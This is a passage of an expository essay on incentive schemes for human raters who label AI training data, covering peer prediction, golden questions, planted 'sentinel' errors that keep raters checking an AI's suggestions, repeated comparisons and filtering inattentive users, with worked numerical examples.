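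But converting the score into a single lottery discards most of its information. If the score is simple agreement over 100 comparisons, the lottery is a tenth as sensitive as the score. Zhang and colleagues reduce this loss by dividing the comparisons into K separate groups, running a lottery for each and averaging the results. The average is √K times as sensitive as a single lottery.

One of their datasets consists of yes-or-no judgements about whether chemical compounds are suitable for synthesis. Under the model they fitted to it, two people who make an effort agree 74% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. Their formulas imply that over 100 judgements, skipping 10% of the work lowers a person's score by 0.42 standard deviations under simple agreement, but by only 0.13 under correlated agreement with a lottery for each pair of questions.

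Simple agreement is therefore the better measure of effort, but it can reward false reports when one answer is much more common, as with the product reviews in the previous section. Suppose A is the better answer in 95% of comparisons and careful raters are right 80% of the time. Two honest raters then agree on 68% of comparisons, while a rater who always says A agrees with an honest rater on 77%.

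Zhang and colleagues' own rule, *enforced agreement*, corrects this for questions with two answers:

1. The company decides in advance how many of a rater's answers will count as A and how many as B, such as 77 and 23 out of 100.
2. If she gives too many As, the company changes the excess to B, choosing which ones at random. It does the same if she gives too many Bs.
3. It scores her by how often the resulting answers match her colleague's.

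A rater who always says A now has 23 of her answers changed at random, and her agreement falls to about 65%. An honest rater has three or four answers changed on average and agrees on about 68%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule has the stronger property whenever finding B better, rather than A, makes a rater think her colleague is more likely to say B. In the example, she puts that chance at 30% if she finds B better and 21% if she finds A better. With three or more possible answers, the rule generally loses the property.

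Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this property saves money. They simulated 50 workers and 500 tasks using the model of the chemical judgements. Each worker did 50 tasks, and five workers did each task. A worker's cost was the square of her effort. The company either paid in proportion to the score or gave a fixed bonus for exceeding the 75th percentile of simulated scores. Pay could not fall below zero.

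A comparison of the total payments needed for four levels of effort used 10,000 simulated samples to estimate how the scores responded. Enforced agreement with a bonus was the cheapest combination, and its advantage over the best linear payment grew with the level of effort. More sensitive scoring rules generally needed smaller payments.

These savings are an upper estimate for two reasons. The totals for the bonus schemes leave out the requirement that pay cover the workers' costs, which Zhang and colleagues show as a separate minimum. The simulation also sets the bonus so that a worker gains nothing from a small change in effort, but doesn't check whether she would do better by making no effort. In the project example, the $1,080 bonus met the first condition, but a worker would still have done better by making no effort.

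Stochastic dominance does not guarantee honest reporting in tournaments either. Raters' scores depend on one another's reports, so a dishonest rater can lower her own score and still improve her chance of outranking the others. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to design a peer-prediction rule that keeps raters honest when pay depends on rank.

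## When agreement or accuracy can be had without effort

The two friends who chose A on odd-numbered items had to arrange it beforehand, but strangers can coordinate without communicating if they all notice the same feature of an item. Suppose every rater picks the longer chatbot answer without reading either one, and the longer answer is listed first in half the comparisons. Like the two friends, they score 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.18 for raters who read. At $1.11 a point, they earn $0.56 per comparison, while raters who read earn $0.20, which just covers the cost of reading.

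Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays more than honest work, but their proof applies only to items that look alike before anyone works on them. It therefore doesn't cover answers of different lengths, which contributors can tell apart without effort.

### Cues that everyone can see

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, explain why peer prediction fails when raters can use such cues. A rater can examine an item in several ways, some of which take less effort than others. A student grading an essay can glance at its length, skim it for grammar or read it for quality. Students who only skim may agree with one another more than careful readers do, because people disagree less about grammar than about the strength of an argument. A rule that rewards agreement pays the same whatever the raters agreed about, so students can earn more by skimming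 than by reading carefully.

In their example, half the essays are good. Good essays are well written 80% of the time and poor ones 20% of the time, while length is unrelated to quality. Evaluators always agree about length, judge the writing correctly 90% of the time and judge quality correctly 70% of the time. Judging length, writing and quality takes the most efficient evaluators 1, 2 and 5 units of effort respectively, treated here as dollars. The table applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to these figures.

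| What both evaluators report | Cost of effort | Agreement on the same essay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | $1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Writing | $2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| Quality | $5 | 58% | 0.08 |

Here, honestly reporting quality is not even an equilibrium. If everyone else reports quality, an evaluator who reports on the writing instead will match a colleague 59.6% of the time, compared with 58% if she reports quality. This is because her judgement of the writing matches the true quality 74% of the time, while her judgement of quality is right only 70% of the time.

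Experts can have the same reason to misreport as the rater who noticed the dangerous dose. Kong and Schoenebeck use the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so an expert whose pay depends on matching them should say Florida too, even though she knows the answer is Maine.

### Paying only for what reading adds

Kong and Schoenebeck address the problem by paying a rater for what her report reveals about a colleague's judgement of quality beyond what the colleague's lower-effort judgements already reveal. They measure this with mutual information.

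An evaluator who judges length, writing and quality provides 0.9305 units of information about a colleague's judgements of all three. One who judges only length and writing provides 0.9190. If the buyer paid the same for every unit, it would have to pay about $261 a unit to make judging quality worth the extra $3 of effort. An evaluator who judged all three would then receive $243 for $5 of work, and one who judged only length would receive $181 for $1 of work.

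The difference is proportionally much larger once the buyer sets aside what the colleague's judgements of length and writing reveal. A full reading then provides 0.0115 units of information about the colleague's judgement of quality, compared with 0.0041 for an evaluator who stops at the writing. Under Kong and Schoenebeck's cheapest solution, the buyer pays about $424 a unit for this information, $0.56 a unit for information about the writing and almost nothing for information about length. An evaluator who reads for quality receives $5, which covers her effort, while one who stops at the writing receives $1.86 for $2 of work. Two of the ten evaluators can read for $5. The other eight would need $10 and do not take part, so the buyer pays about $10 in total.

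The buyer cannot observe these amounts of information, so it has to estimate them from reports. In one version of the scheme, raters report their own judgement and can add what a less careful person would say. The buyer then applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction only among items that share the same features that take little effort to notice. For chatbot answers, it would group all the comparisons in which the longer answer came first. Raters who always pick the longer answer give the same label to every item in that group, so they score zero.

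This requires an ordering of the ways to examine an item. One ranks above another if a rater cannot do it without also doing the other. Reading for quality ranks above checking the grammar, because nobody can read an essay closely without seeing how it is written. Careful raters therefore know what careless ones would say and can report it. The buyer and the raters must know the ordering in advance, or the buyer must learn it from a large number of items. (Kong and Schoenebeck's analysis of the learning version assumes an unlimited number.)

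The ordering fails if raters coordinate on something a careful reader would overlook, such as the third letter of the third word, an example from Kong and Schoenebeck. The remedy also needs at least two raters for whom the full reading is worthwhile, and the other raters must believe that those raters will do it. If nobody reads for quality, the buyer has no judgements of quality to compare.

### Spot checks with and without peer comparison

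Kong and Schoenebeck were responding to a more pessimistic paper, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). It considers payment rules that use only raters' reports, work for any group of three or more raters, and do not require the buyer to know how the reports are related. It proves that, for any such rule, there are situations in which every rater would be better off if they all reported a cue that takes no effort to observe than if they all worked honestly. The proof relies on the buyer not knowing how the reports are related. If the cue follows the same statistical pattern as careful judgements, the rule must pay the same for both, and raters who use the cue save the effort.

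The buyer can break the tie by having a trusted person check some of the items. It can then use peer prediction to pay for the unchecked items, or pay a flat amount for them. Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction needs at least as many checks as flat payment if the buyer wants honest work to be the best equilibrium for the raters, even though peer prediction also uses the other raters' reports. The result covers every peer-prediction rule of this general kind that they knew of, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues.

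Suppose raters can either read the answers, at a cost of $0.20, or pick the longer one, which is better half the time. A trusted person who is always right checks some of the items, and the buyer pays $5 a point for agreement beyond chance. On a checked item, a rater who reads earns 0.30 points and one who picks the longer answer earns nothing. On an unchecked item under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, raters earn 0.18 points each if they all read and 0.50 each if they all pick the longer answer.

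| Pay for unchecked items | What the buyer wants | Share of items it must check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Reading is best whatever the others do | 13% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Honest work pays better than following the cue together | 58% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Honest work is an equilibrium | 0% |

With flat pay, the checks only have to make up for the effort of reading, but with peer prediction they also have to outweigh what raters earn by following the cue together. The buyer could reduce the 58% by paying less for agreement on unchecked items, but it falls to 13% only when that payment reaches zero.

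The result in the last row depends on what the buyer wants. A buyer who trusts raters to settle on honest work needs no checks. Gao and colleagues require more because raters would all prefer the equilibrium in which nobody reads.

They also assume that the buyer does not care how much it pays out, which suits a teacher awarding marks better than a company paying wages, and that the buyer chooses which items to check without looking at the reports. Gao and colleagues suggest that using the reports to target checks might be more efficient. For example, a company that suspected its raters of picking longer answers could check the comparisons where they all picked the longer one.

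Another way to reduce the number of checks is to use them only at the top of a hierarchy. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme for student graders, by de Alfaro and co-authors, in which trusted graders check only the top layer of students and peer prediction covers the layers below. Honest work is then the only equilibrium, provided that the checks give the top layer enough incentive and every student knows which layer she is in.

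### When an AI supplies the answer

Many labelling tools show raters an AI's answer and ask them to correct it if necessary. All the raters see this suggestion without any effort, and it is usually right, unlike a judgement based on an answer's length. A rater who copies it can therefore do well whether the company checks her answers against the truth or compares them with her colleagues' answers.

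*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rational rater may copy an AI even when she would be more accurate on her own. Suppose a right label pays $0.70 more than a wrong one and the AI is right 70% of the time. The rater would be right 80% of the time if she read the item, but she would need at least $0.20 to make that effort worthwhile. Reading would earn her only $0.07 more on average, so she copies the AI, even if she knows exactly how accurate they both are.

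The problem gets worse as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, build on work by Bastani and Cachon, who called it the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The rater chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which also determines how likely she is to catch an error. She does not introduce errors of her own, so her final answer is right with probability

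1 − p(1 − e).

Suppose that catching a share e of the errors costs her e²/2 dollars per item and that she earns a bonus R for each correct answer. Raising e slightly increases her expected bonus at a rate of Rp and her cost at a rate of e, so she chooses e = Rp. To get her to catch half the errors of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the company must set

R = 0.5 / 0.01 = $50.

She earns this bonus 99.5% of the time, so her expected pay is $49.75 for effort that costs her $0.125. If she made no effort, she would still expect $49.50.

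| AI's error rate | Bonus for a correct answer | Expected pay per item | Errors caught per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | 5 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | 0.5 |

Yin and colleagues prove that this happens under any payment that is linear in the number of correct answers. To keep effort above a fixed level, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, whether the company checks all of the answers or only some. They also prove that under any payment based on accuracy, including one with a pass mark, a risk-neutral rater's expected pay must still grow without limit, at least in proportion to log(1/p).

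A company facing these costs might reasonably give up on oversight. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three possible responses: delaying using advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people more engaged. It also suggests that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail, because they can save their effort for those cases.

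### What the impossibility theorems assume

Both theorems assume that pay cannot be negative. Yin and colleagues do not consider fines, but their model can be used to calculate the effect of one. Suppose the company pays $0.375 per item and fines the rater $50 for each error. Effort reduces her expected fine at the same rate as it raised her expected bonus, so she again catches half the AI's errors. Her expected fine is 0.005 × $50 = $0.25, so the company pays her $0.125 per item on average instead of $49.75, which exactly covers the cost of her effort.

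The pay floor makes the cost enormous because, without fines, the company has to reward the rater for the 99% of answers that the AI would have got right anyway. But few raters would accept the fine, since they would lose almost $50 on one item in 200, which is more than they would earn from another 130 items.

The second theorem also assumes, only in its proof, that a single payment rule must work at every error rate. A company that knows the error rate can choose a rule to suit it. At an error rate of 1%, it could give the rater 100 items and pay her $82.13 if every answer is right. Her best choice of effort is again 0.5. She earns the bonus 61% of the time, so her expected pay is $49.75 for the batch, or about $0.50 per item. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 items would keep the cost at about $0.50 per item.

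This avoids unlimited pay per item, but the company must know the right answer for every item in the batch, and the batch has to grow as the AI improves. A risk-averse rater would also want more money to accept a 39% chance of earning nothing.

The theorems also assume that effort stays fixed as the AI improves, although the company may then want less of it. If the AI errs with probability p and each error costs the company V dollars, the efficient effort is pV. Catching half the errors of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time is therefore efficient only if each error costs $50. Even then, the effort prevents $0.25 of damage per item, so the company would lose money by paying $49.75 for it. As p falls, the efficient effort falls too, unless the remaining errors are more costly. The paradox therefore matters most where mistakes are rare and very expensive.

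### Planting the AI's mistakes

Yin and colleagues' solution is to make the AI wrong more often on the items that determine pay. The company deliberately shows the rater a wrong suggestion on a small share ρ of items, called *sentinels*, and pays a bonus b each time she corrects one. If she can't tell which items are sentinels, her best effort on every item is

e = ρb

which does not depend on the AI's error rate. With 5% sentinels and a $10 bonus, she catches half the errors, and her expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 = $0.25 per item.

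Sentinels are golden questions for which the suggestion on the screen is always wrong. If the company instead used ordinary golden questions for 5% of the items, the AI would already have answered 99% of them correctly, so the bonus would have to be $1,000 and expected pay would again be $49.75.

The $0.25 is still twice the cost of the rater's effort, because the company cannot fine her for missing a sentinel. If an error costs the company $50, her effort also saves it $0.25 per item, so it gains nothing. The company would do better to halve the bonus to $5. She would then catch a quarter of the errors, saving the company $0.125 per item for about $0.06 in pay. Sentinels make oversight affordable, but the company still buys less of it than it would if it could see her effort.

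### Whether raters can spot the sentinels

A rater who could recognize sentinels would check only those. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to disguise them. The company can alter the AI's answer, which is easy on a large scale but may produce errors that look unnatural. Or it can reuse real mistakes that earlier raters corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply. In either case, the rater should have to check the suggestion to find out that it is wrong.

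The scheme still induces some effort when raters can partly tell which items are sentinels. If a rater thinks an ordinary item has a 4% chance of being a sentinel, rather than 5%, she catches 40% of its errors instead of 50%. If she is sure it is not a sentinel, she makes no effort.

The greater danger may be that she learns what kind of error to look for. With 5% sentinels and an AI that is otherwise wrong 1% of the time, about 84% of the wrong suggestions she sees are planted. If the planted errors are mostly misspelled names and wrong dates, she can collect the bonus by checking names and dates, and miss a flawed argument. Yin and colleagues argue that it does no harm if planted errors are easier to correct than natural ones, as long as they take the same work to find. A company could test this by comparing how often raters catch each kind, though it would need to know the right answers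 to many ordinary items.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme with simulated raters. They used a Pew Research Center survey from after the 2020 US election to estimate approval of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and a protein dataset to estimate how two properties of proteins are related. An AI model predicted every answer, and the raters checked some of its predictions. Their method combines sentinels with a rule for choosing the most informative items. For the same precision, it cost about 80% less on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data than alternatives that had no sentinels and paid for an effort of 0.8.

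The simulated raters responded to pay as the model predicts, so these savings do not show how real people would behave. Yin and colleagues relaxed that assumption in two more tests on the survey data. In one, raters could partly tell sentinels from ordinary items, so they thought an ordinary item was less likely to be a sentinel. In the other, they put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the company expected. The method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives in both tests.

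A precise estimate can still be biased here, because the method scales up the raters' corrections according to the share of errors it expects them to catch. Suppose the AI's predictions are off by four percentage points on average, and the company expects raters to catch 80% of the errors when they really catch 40%. The method then removes only half the bias, leaving the estimate off by two points. The company can avoid this by using the sentinels to measure the share that raters catch, provided that raters treat sentinels like any other item.

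### Raters who bring their own chatbot

The company can plant errors only in an AI that it controls. A rater can paste the item into her own chatbot and compare its answer with the AI's suggestion. If her chatbot answers 99% of the sentinels correctly, her expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.99 × $10, or about $0.50 per item, without reading anything. A careful rater who follows the model earns $0.25 and spends half of it on effort. The company is then paying for the use of a second chatbot, which it could have run itself for less. If both systems make the same ordinary error, it goes uncorrected.

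When the company doesn't control the AI, Yin and colleagues suggest adding items that the AI is known to get wrong. They acknowledge that this may make the items less representative. Such items also become harder to find as chatbots improve. To find 50 of them, a company would have to test about 5,000 items with known answers if the chatbot's error rate were 1%, and about 50,000 if it were 0.1%. The cost of finding sentinels rises in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate, but the bonuses do not. The company must also guess which chatbot the raters use, and start again when they switch.

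### Raters who share the same AI

Yin and colleagues treat paying for agreement as one of the accuracy-based rules their theorems cover, assuming the other raters are independent. Raters who see the same suggestion are not independent, which makes the problem worse.

Suppose two raters check yes-or-no answers from the same AI and earn a bonus when they match. When the AI is right, they match whether or not they check. When it is wrong, they match if both catch the error or both miss it. If the second rater catches half the errors, the first will match half the time on those items, no matter how carefully the first rater checks. If the second catches fewer than half, checking makes the first less likely to match. So no bonus can sustain an equilibrium in which both raters catch half the errors. At an error rate of 1%, a bonus of at least $100 could sustain one in which both catch every error,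 but they would match just as often by copying all of the AI's answers.

Subtracting agreement across different items does not solve this. If the AI's answer is yes half the time, raters who copy it score 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, just like raters who always choose the longer answer. Giving the raters different AIs would help only to the extent that the AIs made different mistakes.

Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy does remove the reward for copying. They suggest that machine learning could supply the cheap judgements, and the AI's suggestion could serve as one of them. The company would then apply the subtraction only among items on which the AI gave the same answer, and raters who copied would score zero. But raters who each caught half the errors would score only about 0.005 points on average, because they would depart from the AI's answer so rarely. At an error rate of 1%, a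 point would have to be worth about $50.50 to make that effort an equilibrium. (At that price, each rater's best effort is simply to match her colleague's, so making no effort is an equilibrium too.)

Expected pay would be only $0.25 per item if raters could owe money for a negative score. If the company instead added a point to every score, as Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest, it would pay about $50.75 per item, slightly more than it would for accuracy alone.

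## Preference labels: measuring care where raters may rightly disagree

Golden questions measure care because they have known answers, but many preference comparisons have no right answer. Liu and colleagues show two chatbot answers about the history of the bed. Both trace beds from simple ancient platforms to those of today. Two people could read them closely and prefer different ones, so neither choice would be evidence of carelessness.

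The company cannot judge a rater by the finished chatbot either, because before training it pools her labels with those of many other raters, and often with data from AI systems. It tests the chatbot on dozens of measures, but disappointing results would not show whose labels were at fault.

### Two models of care

When careful people disagree, the company can only ask that a rater's labels reflect what such people would choose. Let p be the share of them who would prefer the first answer. Under the commitment-rate model, a rater who reads a share η of the comparisons and guesses on the rest chooses the first answer with probability

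1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

In their study of golden questions, Liu and colleagues also describe a rater whose carelessness affects every label a little. She follows the Bradley-Terry model, but carelessness shrinks the gap she perceives between the two answers' scores, r₁ and r₂. She chooses the first answer with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−θ(r₁ − r₂))]

where θ runs from 0 for coin flips to 1 for full care. The number θ is an *inverse temperature*: the lower it is, the more random her choices are.

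The table compares two half-careful raters, one with η = 0.5 and the other with θ = 0.5.

| Careful people who prefer the first answer | Chosen by a rater with η = 0.5 | Chosen by a rater with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 65% | 67% |
| 99% | 75% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 75% | 99% |

The models make similar predictions for close comparisons but different ones for obvious comparisons. Someone who flips a coin on half the items will get many obvious ones wrong, while a hasty reader will still notice most obvious differences. If real raters are hasty readers, very easy golden questions will reveal little about their effort.

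### Checking against an expert

A company can ask an expert to label some of the same comparisons and see how often the rater agrees. Suppose the rater chooses the first answer with probability 1/2 + a and the expert does so with probability 1/2 + b. If they judge independently, they agree with probability

(1/2 + a)(1/2 + b) + (1/2 − a)(1/2 − b) = 1/2 + 2ab.

Here a is η(p − 1/2). If p_e is the expert's probability of choosing the first answer, b is p_e − 1/2, so

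agreement = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2).

If p and p_e are both 0.6, a rater who reads every comparison agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who always flips a coin agrees 50%. Agreement with the expert is a poor measure of the rater's care because the expert's label is just one person's opinion.

Liu and colleagues calculate how many checks a company would need in the best case. They imagine a checker who must tell a fully committed rater from one whose commitment rate is below some threshold, such as 80%. The checker can make two mistakes, passing a careless rater or failing a careful one. After n checks, the probabilities of these mistakes add up to at least

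½ × exp(−nD)

where D measures how different the two raters' labels look. When most comparisons are close calls, D is small and the checker needs many of them.

They then estimated p for the comparisons in four preference datasets, using reward models for two, human quality scores for another and GPT-4 scores for the last. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the company would need to check about 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. It would need far fewer on Skywork, a curated collection, because most of the comparisons there have a clear winner.

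These figures are optimistic because they assume the checker knows the exact value of p for every comparison. A real expert supplies one label per item and does not know how many other people would agree with it. Even under this assumption, if each rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week and the company checks her weekly, experts would have to label hundreds of comparisons for every rater. Liu and colleagues point out that the company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, and would then need a way to check the experts.

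### Showing the same comparison twice

Liu and colleagues propose checking each rater against herself. The company shows her some of the comparisons twice and counts how often she gives the same label both times. Differences in taste between raters don't affect this count.

In their model, a rater who flips a coin matches her first label half the time. One who reads the comparison matches it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. Averaging over the comparisons she reads and those she doesn't gives

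self-agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, a rater who reads every comparison agrees with herself 95% of the time, and one who reads 80% of them agrees with herself 86% of the time. The table compares self-agreement with expert checks in which the rater and the expert have the same p. The last column gives the approximate number of checks needed to tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, using a standard normal approximation.

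| Check | Agreement if η = 1 | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, people split 60–40 | 52.0% | 51.6% | about 169,000 |
| Expert, people split 80–20 | 68.0% | 64.4% | about 1,900 |
| Expert, people split 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Same rater again, δ = 0.1 | 95.0% | 86.0% | about 110 |

Repeated comparisons have the largest advantage over an expert where people disagree most. Liu and colleagues show that repeats are more informative than an expert whenever 1 − δ exceeds the average of 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2). That average is only 0.04 in the first row of the table, so comparing a rater's answers with her own earlier ones would be a better check than comparing them with the expert's, even if she often changed her mind.

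But δ may not be small on close comparisons. A 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer the first answer and 40% firmly prefer the second. It could also mean that each person leans slightly towards the first answer and would choose it 60% of the time. In the second case, a careful rater would match her own earlier label only 52% of the time, and the repeat check would be no better than checking against an expert's label. Liu and colleagues vary δ in their simulations, up to 0.2 when they test how it affects the company's payoff, but they do not measure it in real raters.

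The formula also assumes that a rater who reads a comparison the first time will read it the second time. If she instead decides independently each time and reads 80% of comparisons, she reads both copies only 64% of the time, and her self-agreement falls to 79%. The company would then estimate her commitment rate at 64% instead of 80%. It would overestimate the rate for a rater who remembers her first answers, because she can repeat them without reading anything.

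### Careless raters who follow a rule

The repeat check depends most on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one agrees with herself 100% of the time. A careful rater does so 95% of the time, so the company would rate the careless one higher.

Liu and colleagues do not consider this rater when they present the check. Their closest remark is about expert checks, where they note that a careless rater with a predictable pattern is easier to detect. But with repeated comparisons, a careless rater who follows a fixed pattern based on the answers themselves is harder to detect.

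The problem becomes more serious when pay depends on self-agreement. Liu and colleagues simulated a company that tried 30 different bonus contracts and learned from 100 repeated comparisons per round which one worked best. After 1,500 rounds, it did almost as well as if it had known the best contract from the start. That contract paid a bonus for self-agreement of at least 85%, and under it the simulated raters read about 82% of the comparisons. A rater who always picked the longer answer would collect the bonus every time without reading any of them.

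The company can catch some raters who follow a fixed rule by swapping the two answers when it repeats a comparison. A rater who always clicks on the first answer will then contradict herself on every repeat. Swapping doesn't catch a rater who chooses by length, because the order doesn't affect which answer is longer.

Comparing labels with an expert's might also fail to catch a rater who always picks the longer answer. Suppose that in every comparison 60% of careful people prefer the longer answer, and the expert also chooses it 60% of the time. This rater then agrees with the expert 60% of the time, compared with 52% for a careful rater. Golden questions can catch her if the shorter answer is clearly better in enough of them.

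### Choosing golden questions

Liu and colleagues require golden questions to have clear answers and closely resemble the ordinary questions. The company should use a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, since raters may learn to recognize a smaller set.

To find suitable questions on a large scale, Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model:

1. For each comparison, the reward model estimates the probability that people prefer the first answer.
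2. The company ranks the comparisons by how far this probability is from 1/2.
3. It takes the comparisons at the top of the list, and human experts can remove any that are unsuitable.

The ranking was tested on six datasets by checking how often the reward model's preferred answer matched the recorded label. In most datasets, the two matched on more than 90% of the comparisons in the most certain tenth. Two other reward models gave similar results.

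Some of these datasets were easier than the work a company would give its raters. Liu and colleagues kept only the comparisons between a safe answer and an unsafe one in PKU-SafeRLHF, and they removed the ties from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by chatbot users. The labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so agreement there does not show that people would find the answers clear. A 10% error rate would be high for questions that determine pay, so the final check by experts is important.

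The clearest questions may not be the most informative about raters' care. Under the commitment-rate model, a clearer question always gives more information. Under the temperature model, a small lapse from full care is easiest to detect with a question that about 92% of careful raters get right. Such a question gives about 50 times as much information as one that 99.99% get right, because even a hasty rater rarely misses the easier question.

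### An experiment with paid raters

Liu and colleagues also tried golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers to potentially harmful requests and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both golden questions right.

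For 45 raters, the golden questions were two ordinary comparisons on which the reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and said which response to select. Surveys often use instructed questions like these. The table shows how accurately each group answered the other seven comparisons.

| Type of golden question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
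|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying good raters. The results are consistent with this, but the gaps differ by only about four points. With 45 raters of each type and seven answers per rater, the standard error of that difference is at least five points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

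The comparison may also have been unfair to the instructed questions. One of them told raters to select an answer that explained how to hurt an ex-partner on social media. Their task was to choose the safer answer, so a careful rater who kept to it would have failed the check.

The experiment tested how well the questions separated good raters from bad ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary-looking questions had a stronger influence on raters' behavior, but a wider gap between good and bad raters doesn't show that anyone took more care. Nor could the experiment show whether the bonus made raters more careful, because both groups could earn the same bonus and there was no group without one.

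### What easy questions do to care on hard ones

The seven other comparisons in the experiment were also easy. Liu and colleagues chose ones where a reward model gave the recorded label a probability above 90%, so they could treat that label as correct. The experiment therefore did not measure how carefully people handled close comparisons.

Paying for easy questions may give raters no reason to work on the hard ones. In the earlier example, 5% of the comparisons are golden, a rater earns $10 for each golden one answered correctly, and reading a comparison costs the rater $0.20 on average. Suppose that 30% of the ordinary comparisons are as clear as the golden ones, and that a glance, which costs the rater $0.02, is enough to tell whether a comparison is clear and to answer it if it is. The table compares a rater who reads everything with one who glances at each comparison and flips a coin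 when the answer isn't obvious.

| Rater | Golden questions right | Expected bonus per comparison | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 90% | $0.45 | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| Glances, then guesses if unsure | 90% | $0.45 | $0.02 | $0.43 |

Judging by their answers to the golden questions, both raters appear fully committed, although the second judges only 30% of the ordinary comparisons. A larger bonus would not change her behavior, because she already earns as much of it as the careful rater does. Liu and colleagues exclude her case from both of their models by assuming that a rater takes the same care with every comparison.

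The two requirements for golden questions, that they have clear answers and resemble the other questions, conflict when most comparisons are close calls. The clearest comparisons differ from the rest even if the format is identical. The company also pays for care on the comparisons where it least needs human judgement, because the reward model could already predict the answers.

Repeating some of the close comparisons would expose the second rater's coin flips. But if she instead picked the longer answer whenever she was unsure, she would pass both the golden questions and the repeats.

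### Users as unpaid annotators

Chatbot companies can also collect preferences from the people who use their products. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions but have no obligation to choose carefully. The company can't insert golden questions, because users decide what to ask, and it can't require them to judge the same answers twice.

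Cai and Li propose taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ at 0.6, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time and one who clicks at random does so 50% of the time. The company doesn't need to examine the questions or the responses. It estimates attentiveness with a standard method called expectation-maximization:

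1. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users.
2. It uses each user's choices to work out how attentive that user is likely to be.
3. It updates its guess to fit these results, and repeats the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

The company then trains on labels from the users it considers attentive. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models in their experiments. They also prove that the estimates converge to the truth as the number of users and the number of choices per user grow, provided μ is known and the same for everyone.

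We cannot estimate both a user's attentiveness and μ, the probability that an attentive user picks the stronger model, from the user's choices alone. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, μ could be 0.6 and the user fully attentive, or μ could be 1 and the user's attentiveness only 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ separately by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons. With 50 labels and a μ of 0.6, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, which is enough to change the attentiveness estimate substantially. For a user who chose the stronger model 55% of the time, estimated attentiveness would be 0.5 if μ were estimated at 0.6, but 1 if μ were estimated at 0.55.

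Each user must also make about 270 comparisons before the company can tell whether they are fully attentive or clicking at random, if μ is 0.6 and the company accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error. Using two models that differ more in quality would reduce this number, but more users would receive a clearly worse answer.

If the company assumes that μ is the same for everyone, it can mistake differences in taste for differences in care. A user who sincerely likes both models' styles equally will choose each model half the time, and the company will discard those labels as careless. If the stronger model tends to write longer responses, a user who always picks the longer one will look highly attentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their questions when μ varies. This helps when people differ because they ask about different things, but it helps less when they want different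 things from the same answer.

### Raters without a settled preference

Every measure so far assumes that a careful person has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not express one. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

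They divide responses into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms while answering, and that might change with the wording or context.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if it is not fully settled.

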